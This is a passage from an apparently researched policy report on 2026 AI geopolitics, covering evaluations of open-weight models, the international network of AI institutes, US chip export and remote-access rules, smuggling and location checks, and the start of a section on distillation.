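K3.1 Pro was also still very capable after the reduction. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in December it matched Mythos 5, the leading closed model in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. On one of them, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, a difference that could easily be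 due to chance. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. The July finding that Chinese open models were far behind the best American ones was still roughly right about the gap in months, but it gave little indication of how capable a model anyone could download by the end of the year.

### The network of institutes

Governments have also tried to agree on common methods. NIST records that Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes during the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year.

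In the network's joint exercises, several members run the same tests and compare results. The exercises began with an open-weight model from Meta and later covered several languages and AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Comparing results can show when two countries disagree about a model only because they set up the test differently. The exercises also give an advantage to members with large technical teams, such as Britain, because other members often start from tests those teams have already built.

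No Chinese body was among the network's founders. Chinese developers therefore face tests whose common methods were developed without China, and Beijing has reason to support its own forum. In his Shanghai speech, Xi promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Kenya and Singapore are the network's only founding members from those regions.

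## Selling AI chips: from country tiers to case-by-case sales to China

No government could stop people from downloading Kimi K3, but the United States had some control over the chips that Moonshot and its rivals could buy for their next models. From October 2022 Washington tried to deny China the best AI chips. In January 2025 it planned to ration them across most of the world, and later that year it began to promote them to friendly governments. Since January 2026 it has also licensed sales of some older chips to China. These changes reflect a disagreement about whether the United States gains more influence by withholding chips or by selling them.

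### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the leading AI chips but do not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H200, using machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Its processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it running. Most of this memory comes from South Korea.

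China has its own chip designers, but its factories cannot produce as many advanced chips as its AI companies want, as Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). Export controls have kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (early 2025). SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, therefore uses an older type of machine and prints fine patterns in several passes, which adds steps and ruins more chips. In December 2024 the United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei's Ascend AI chips needed. But the press had reported the plan six months earlier, so Huawei had time to stockpile the memory.

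Because much of this supply chain is abroad, American officials rely on the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to foreign-made items that meet two conditions. The item must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. It must also be going to a destination or user that the rule covers. An H200 from Taiwan meets both conditions when the buyer is in China, even if the chip never enters the United States. A company that ignores the rule risks penalties and the loss of its own American supplies. Washington used the rule against Huawei in 2020 and extended it to AI chips for China in October 2022.

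This legal reach also affects allies. Rhodium Group describes a December 2024 rule that could cover a chipmaking machine built anywhere if it contained a single American chip. Partner countries such as Germany were exempt, while South Korea and Singapore faced the restrictions unless they aligned their own controls with Washington's. Japan and the Netherlands, which Washington had lobbied for years, extended their controls to spare parts and upgrades but refused to stop their companies from servicing machines already in China, arguing that Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work. American pressure seems to have changed allied policy, but allies stopped where they thought their companies would lose business for little benefit.

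### How the rules measure a chip

American export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes different operations comparable. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it is half as fast, so its TPP is the same.

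The manufacturers' published speeds give these figures for four chips:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, while Blackwell chips are well over both limits.

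TPP is a poor guide to how well a chip handles some uses, such as running a finished model to answer questions, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power but over 80% of its memory bandwidth, so a limit based on TPP alone would understate how useful the H20 is for this.

### Denial from October 2022

The October 2022 controls were meant to keep powerful AI chips out of China and to stop Chinese factories from making equivalents. American officials expected Chinese developers' equipment to fall further behind with each new generation of chips. They did not offer to lift the controls in return for a change in Chinese policy, so this was attrition in Fishman's sense.

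Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that stayed within the limits. The first rules restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold the H800, a version of the banned H100 with slower connections. BIS closed that loophole a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20. DeepSeek built its early models partly with H800s but still named the shortage of advanced chips as its main problem. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng: "Money has never been the problem for us".

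### The three groups of the AI Diffusion Rule

A week before it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and then relaxed it for some countries. Rhodium Group describes three groups:

- Eighteen close partners kept essentially unrestricted access.
- China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained effectively cut off.
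- All other countries could buy chips subject to caps and security conditions.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it did not cover open-weight models. A company could therefore need a licence to send the weights of a leading American closed model to a data centre in India, while anyone there could download DeepSeek's open-weight R1, which came out a week after the rule.

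Under the rule, cloud companies that wanted to build large data centres in the middle group of countries could apply for a special authorisation, but had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres and supply chains. American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The authorisation made access to chips depend on a specific change that Washington wanted in other countries, unlike the denial of chips to China.

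The bargain was never tested, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, although the text was still in the regulations a year later. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS confirmed that an older restriction still applies, under which exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere abroad. They therefore need one to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but might not need one to supply a Malaysian company there.

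The rule caused problems even without being enforced. It divided the EU's single market by placing some member states in the first group and others in the middle one. According to Egan, it also showed other countries that Washington was "willing and able to control AI compute access", which gave even friendly governments a reason to look for other suppliers.

### Promotion and the Gulf agreements

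The Trump administration took almost the opposite view for countries outside China. It reasoned that if American companies supplied the world's data centres, other countries would build on American technology and have less reason to buy Chinese chips. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software.

The Gulf agreements of May 2025 were the largest early example. The United Arab Emirates planned a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the United States was to allow it to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi agreement consisted of company deals worth more than $80 billion. Egan supported the approach but noted that the security terms were still under discussion, and warned against letting the Gulf states overtake the United States in computing power.

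The Emirates also provide some of the best evidence that access to chips can change behaviour. In December 2023 the chief executive of G42, the Emirati AI company behind the Abu Dhabi campus, told the Financial Times that it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 needed American chips, which Washington could refuse, so it gave up suppliers it would probably have kept otherwise. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 a few months later, so the company seems to have been induced to switch as much as threatened.

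American influence could weaken once the chips arrive, because Washington can withhold the next shipment but cannot easily recover half a million chips already in Abu Dhabi. If American developers come to rely on computing power in the Gulf, the Emirates will also gain some influence over them.

### H200 sales to China from January 2026

Policy towards China changed more erratically. The administration banned sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the ban within months. In December it announced that it would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Khawam attributes the reasoning to David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own chip industry.

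A BIS rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie, an exporter must meet conditions that include the following:

- *American supply.* The sale must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- *Volume.* China and Macau may receive no more than half as much of a product, measured in total TPP, as customers in the United States.
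- *Users.* No military or blacklisted user may get the chips or reach them remotely, and the recipient must screen its customers.
- *Disclosure.* The exporter must list remote users connected with China, Russia and several other countries.
- *Testing.* An independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications of each shipment, although it may test a sample.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through America on its way to China. Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips have to take this route.

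Critics doubted that anyone could enforce the conditions. Khawam cites researchers at the think tank CNAS, who pointed out that buyers can redirect chips once in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be both permissive and enforceable, and favoured a complete ban. There were also doubts about how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

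In November, the Republican chairman of a House committee publicly released normally confidential licensing records that showed the scale of the approvals. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. But the tables, dated 11 May, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

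### Beijing's countermeasures

Beijing did much to keep out the chips Washington had approved. It had already told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security. When Washington approved the H200, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). China let in the first chips in August but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

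In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The report said another 600,000 were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because even if the whole $2.4 billion had paid for those chips, each would have cost only $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price.

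Some analysts regard the delays as a negotiating tactic to get better chips on better terms. Beijing also had reason to protect its own chipmakers, and it may have been pursuing both aims. Either way, the American policy required the Chinese government to accept dependence on American chips, which it was unwilling to do.

China has its own chokepoint, since it refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China's commerce ministry announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It would review applications related to advanced chips individually. The rule closely resembled US controls on foreign-made goods.

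After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each side suspended its new rule for a year. Although this was a trade, it is stronger evidence of influence than anything the chip controls achieved in Beijing, because Washington suspended a specific policy soon after a specific threat. Trump approved H200 sales to China a few weeks later, but Nvidia had lobbied for that decision for months, so it is hard to say how much the pressure over minerals contributed.

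### What the controls achieved

The United States has far more computing power than China, although nobody has a complete count. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim compiled public information on about 500 large AI systems and found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners had reasons not to disclose their systems.

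Chinese chip production is also small by comparison. Khawam wrote in March 2026 that the H200 rule would allow China to buy nearly 900,000 chips, roughly twice the forecast output of its own factories in 2026. That implies domestic output equivalent to about 450,000 H200s. Production was improving, however. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that SMIC had raised the share of usable Ascend chips from 20% to 40% by early 2025.

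Estimates of smuggling are much less certain. In a 2025 CNAS report, Grunewald and Fist used press reports and other indirect evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is about right, the H200 rule could allow legal sales of over six times that many chips.

Chip controls have not widened the gap between leading open models, most of them Chinese, and the best closed ones. In 2026 tests, AISI and CAISI found that the open models lagged by roughly four to eight months, and AISI found a shorter lag than in 2025.

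The measured lag is surprisingly short, less than half of what a rough calculation gives. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability about every eight months. At that rate, a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power would need 2.3 halvings, or about 19 months, to catch up with each advance. The estimate is rough because national totals are a poor guide to the size of any one training run, and faster progress in algorithms would shorten the delay. Even so, Chinese developers are probably closing some of the gap by other means, such as distillation, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

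The controls may still be useful, because the gap might have closed without them. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, and named the shortage of computing power as the main constraint. Chip shortages also limit how many people can use a model after training, which the tests do not measure.

### Whether sales create dependence or give up the lead

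Sacks's argument depends on whether each Nvidia chip sold in China takes a sale from Huawei, depriving it of revenue and experience. That would happen if Chinese factories could meet demand, but Chinese companies have asked for millions of chips, far more than those factories can make. Huawei can probably sell everything it produces whether or not Nvidia is allowed in, so imports mainly add to China's total supply. Beijing has also reportedly required companies to buy Chinese chips alongside American ones, which protects Huawei's sales.

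Selling chips also gives a supplier less power over its customers than hosting a model does. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours, but an H200 keeps working for years after Nvidia stops selling it. A cut-off would hurt China gradually, as its needs grew and its chips aged, giving Chinese chipmakers time to improve. Wei Shaojun, of China's semiconductor industry association, described this strategy when he told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

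Sacks's side has some merit. Switching is costly for developers who write software for Nvidia's chips, and a total ban guarantees Chinese chipmakers a home market. According to Rhodium Group, American policymakers had accepted by early 2025 that the controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks this trade-off is worthwhile because he considers the lack of advanced chips the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States.

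The events of 2026 support critics who doubted that chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Beijing rationed the chips Washington offered, so China's drive for self-reliance continued even when American chips were available. Relatively few of the approved chips seem to have reached the mainland, which also limited the harm that critics feared.

### Smuggling and location checks

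Export controls give officials no reliable way to check where a chip is once it has left the United States, as Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In early December 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, according to *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (Scripps News, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

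The Chip Security Act would make exported AI chips easier to trace. One technique estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals cover about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore receives the reply 10 milliseconds after sending the question, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

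A smuggler could still disconnect the chip, although the missing replies would be a warning. The smuggler could also extract the chip's secret key and use it to make another device reply from an approved place. A well-funded state would be harder to stop than a commercial dealer. Ansari suggests that such hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, because preventing all of it is unrealistic.

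The bill has become more cautious over time. The original U.S. Senate text would have required location checks within 180 days. A House version from June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), extended the deadline to a year and allowed alternatives such as regular audits at the customer's site. It also clarified that officials need not require a kill switch or physical changes to the hardware.

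Opponents of location checks worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the checks would create weaknesses in the systems that run on the chips, including allies' systems. The checks could also give other governments a reason to avoid American chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 and cited American proposals to track chips.

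*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia will make some cloud companies outside the United States install software that can track chips for American government audits, although no law yet requires Nvidia to do so. This would help with customers who cooperate, but probably less with those who intend to smuggle chips.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

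By 9 December the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Support grew after senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about smuggling and his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who American officials allege is a Chinese spy. An expert at Brookings told Marketplace that Trump has reason to sign the package because he wants its military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

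The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The text that a House committee approved in January set the ban at two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. This procedure comes from arms sales, where Khawam counts about 300 attempts to block a sale since the 1970s. None succeeded, because Congress would usually have to override a veto. The procedure is more likely to make the administration defend each licence in public. The Senate version from April would also have sped up exports to allies for trusted American companies, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill.

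The Match Act covers chipmaking machines and puts the most direct pressure on allies. It would restrict sales and servicing by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to align their controls. Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a strong reason to resist. Beijing objected in July that the three bills threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

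## Renting AI chips: the American rule of November 2026

While Congress worked on those bills, the Commerce Department turned to chip rental, which gave Chinese AI companies the use of American chips without smuggling. These companies needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, even through a subsidiary abroad, but not to rent them. A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, could legally import the chips and keep them in its own building. Its Chinese customer would send data and code over the internet, train a model on the chips and download the weights.

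The gap dates from January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export law therefore limited who could receive a chip, but not who could use it from another country.

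Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling case, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Renting out chips in this way was legal, but American officials suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China, which was already illegal.

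The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the government's attempt to close the gap. The bureau released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce used its powers under the 2018 export control law to skip the usual prior consultation. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

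### Which rentals need a licence

The new § 744.24 of the export regulations restricts the chips themselves according to who will use them, and does not treat renting as an export. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant volume of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will review applications case by case rather than impose an outright ban.

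The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting through a reseller in Bangkok. But it applies only when someone exports chips or transfers them within a foreign country, so it seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States, even if a Chinese company rents them. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 opinion but does not fully overturn it.

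In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately ignores or avoids the facts. A distributor that ships 5,000 chips to a new data centre without asking who its customers are is therefore taking a legal risk. It would be in a much better position if it had asked careful questions and been told convincing lies.

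If a data centre buys chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer, the change of customer can require a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original purchase. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because it does not allow American export law's usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts.

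Data centres that already provided such services above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions", which would affect the operator's future chip purchases but not the chips it already has. An operator that needs no more American chips could ignore this, but a cloud company usually has to buy each new generation to keep its customers. Morrison Foerster, whose clients include affected companies, calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

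The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A Chinese online retailer can keep renting a large cluster for this purpose without a licence. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption is safe only if somebody knows what the customer is running.

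### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A data centre provides a "significant" volume when the computing power it makes available to these companies exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, the processing measure in American chip rules. Nvidia's H100 has the same processing speed as the H200 and a TPP of 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 chips stay under the threshold and 758 exceed it. Faster chips reach it sooner:

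| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 334 |

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so a customer can rent four full racks without a licence but not five.

Frontier developers use far more chips than this. The largest AI supercomputer in early 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips, according to a survey by Pilz and colleagues. That is about 264 times as many H100-class chips as a Chinese company can rent under the threshold, and developers have built larger systems since.

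Chips with a combined TPP of 12,000,000 would need about ten and a half years to perform 10^26 FLOP, the amount of training compute above which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. These chips can perform up to 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second (12,000,000 trillion divided by 16), but the estimate assumes they achieve 40% of that speed because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. Training with 8-bit numbers could at best halve the time.

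Smaller projects remain possible. At the same speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take just over a year. Ansari notes that the EU presumes models trained with more compute than this to have "high impact capabilities". A customer could also adapt an existing model in much less time, or use the chips to run a finished one. The threshold is therefore a serious obstacle to training a frontier model from scratch, but only a modest one to most other work.

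The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centres" to prevent a cloud company from giving one customer 700 H100s in each of ten buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators to check whether their sites count as linked, and to consider whether to separate the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

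A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated providers. Training one large model across all ten would be difficult, because the chips would constantly have to exchange results over slow connections. Running a finished model would be much easier, since each site could hold a copy and serve different users. This is a sizeable weakness if BIS wants to limit how widely Chinese companies can offer their models as well as how they train them.

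### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them. The rule describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores older licence requirements for three existing groups of countries, which include the Gulf states and China.

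Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need the new licence for the five countries, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. The first reporting cycle began on 1 December, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026). A Malaysian cloud company therefore must get a licence before importing chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. The American company would still need a licence under § 744.24 to serve large Chinese customers from its Malaysian data centre.

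Gayed welcomes the rule because it "explicitly favors" American companies over foreign competitors. The exclusion can also be defended on security grounds, since American officials can investigate and punish a parent company in Seattle more easily than an unfamiliar operator in Johor. But a Malaysian company that screens its customers as carefully as an American one gets no credit for it, except perhaps when BIS considers its application.

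Another part of the rule affects companies in these countries that design their own chips. When a manufacturer such as TSMC receives an order for an advanced chip from a designer that BIS has not approved, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip. The new rule removes some ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. BIS wants to stop companies from getting restricted AI chips by ordering them from factories in a third country.

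Under the rule, Commerce will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It could also blacklist the companies involved. Unlike the June order against Anthropic's models, which made no demand of other states, the rule calls on them to police their data centres.

Singapore was already doing some of this work. In June 2025 its police joined US Commerce Department agents in on-site checks of Megaspeed, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Singapore's government has also confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia. The checks took place more than a year before the rule, so they don't show that the new threat works. Stronger evidence would be Malaysia or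 Thailand starting inspections that it would otherwise have avoided.

### The end of the Diffusion Rule and its control on weights

The same document formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, the limits for each country and the special authorisation for large data centres. Morrison Foerster points out that the foreign direct product rule for AI chips still applies worldwide. A chip made in Taiwan therefore remains subject to American law on its way to a data centre in Malaysia.

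BIS also deleted the control on model weights, so the export control list no longer has an entry written for frontier models. An American company could now put its chips and the weights of its best model in a Brazilian data centre without needing a licence under the old weights control or the new chip rule.

Commerce could still intervene with a private letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. A letter would let officials respond to a particular model or destination, but developers would have no published threshold to plan around. The new rule also leaves the legal status of hosted models unsettled, because it restricts access to chips but not to the output of models running on them.

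### A Commerce rule written by other departments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security and foreign policy. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

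The press release came a few days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized Commerce for being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid the scrutiny of Megaspeed.

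Commerce had apparently been working on the subject too. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cites two people familiar with the process who said before the release that the department was completing such a rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council may have taken over an existing draft, or Commerce may have wanted to make clear whose policy it was.

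The division of responsibility could affect how strictly the rule is applied. BIS still has to handle the licences, and case-by-case review leaves it a lot of discretion. Trump left for Asia on the day of the release and expected to meet Xi Jinping there. If he later wanted better relations with Beijing, his officials could approve more rentals without changing the rule.

### What a data centre can find out about its customers

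BIS expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Its rule on H200 sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January, already required buyers to screen their remote users. The new rule extends this kind of screening to data centres around the world.

Finding a company's owners is only part of the task, because the licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singapore company with a large Chinese investor would fall outside the requirement if it had no parent in China, although the investment should prompt further questions. A Beijing start-up that moved its headquarters to Singapore might also fall outside it, unless its parent kept its headquarters in China.

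Washington suspended the blacklist rule for half-owned companies after Trump and Xi met in 2025, and the rule remains on hold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), issued a week before the remote access rule, prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Washington was therefore asking data centres to trace Chinese owners while delaying a broader ownership rule.

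Once a data centre operator has identified the customer, checking the threshold should be simple. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected, for billing. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a legal limit. Providers would not need to look at the customer's data or code. The November threshold concerns computing speed rather than chip-hours, but the same records would show that too.

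Each provider's records cover only its own service, so they would not show when a customer splits its work among several providers. Providers could compare records, but they would have to share commercially sensitive information with competitors or a government. Ansari thinks identity checks are feasible in the near term and names coordination between providers as the main difficulty.

The exemption for recommender systems is harder to check. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from measurements such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But those tests separated AI training from other kinds of computing, whereas a data centre enforcing the exemption would have to distinguish one kind of AI work from another. Researchers have not systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when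 customers spread training across several providers.

Outside inspectors would learn even less from a building's electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 758 of them use up to about half a megawatt, not counting cooling and other equipment. That is around half a percent of the power used by a 100-megawatt data centre. Inspectors can use power data to help find a large undeclared facility, but not to identify a customer slightly above the threshold in a busy data centre.

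Chips that counted their own operations would provide better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's control software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to be useful. Until then, the rule will work best on operators who want to comply. To catch the others, American officials will need informants, documents or access to the site, and site access usually requires the host government's help.

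### Whether the rule helps Chinese suppliers

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as a step towards closing "dangerous export control loopholes" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He is probably right about large rented training clusters, because data centres now need permission to supply them, and those that do so without it risk losing their supply of future chips. Chinese developers can still make smaller rentals, and any large ones that BIS approves.

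Gayed complains that the Diffusion Rule drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States, and the new rule could push the five named countries towards Chinese suppliers. The operator of a Jakarta data centre that ran on Huawei chips would not need Washington's permission to buy more, or have to explain who its customers were.

Chinese chips are hard to buy in sufficient numbers because China's factories cannot meet demand even at home. An Indonesian operator that could not get a licence would have few immediate alternatives, and might do better to lease its building and power supply to an American cloud company. Gayed expects the American companies to gain most, which seems more plausible for the next year or two than a rapid move to Huawei.

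The push towards Chinese chips is likely to be stronger in China. A developer in Beijing that loses a rented cluster in Malaysia has to find computing power elsewhere, and Chinese chipmakers are the suppliers that are hardest for Washington to cut off. The developer's orders would give them more revenue and experience but leave fewer of their chips for Indonesia or Brazil. The risk to American influence in those countries will grow if Chinese factories start making more chips than China needs.

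## Distillation: training a model on a rival's answers

A Chinese developer that cannot get enough chips can save some computing power by training its model on the answers of a stronger one. Engineers call this distillation, with the stronger model known as the teacher and the new one as the student. Leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But American developers and officials accuse Chinese companies of secretly distilling American models on an enormous scale.

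### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer usually starts with a student model that already handles language well, and then works through four steps:

1. Collect questions or tasks in the area where the student should improve.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers.
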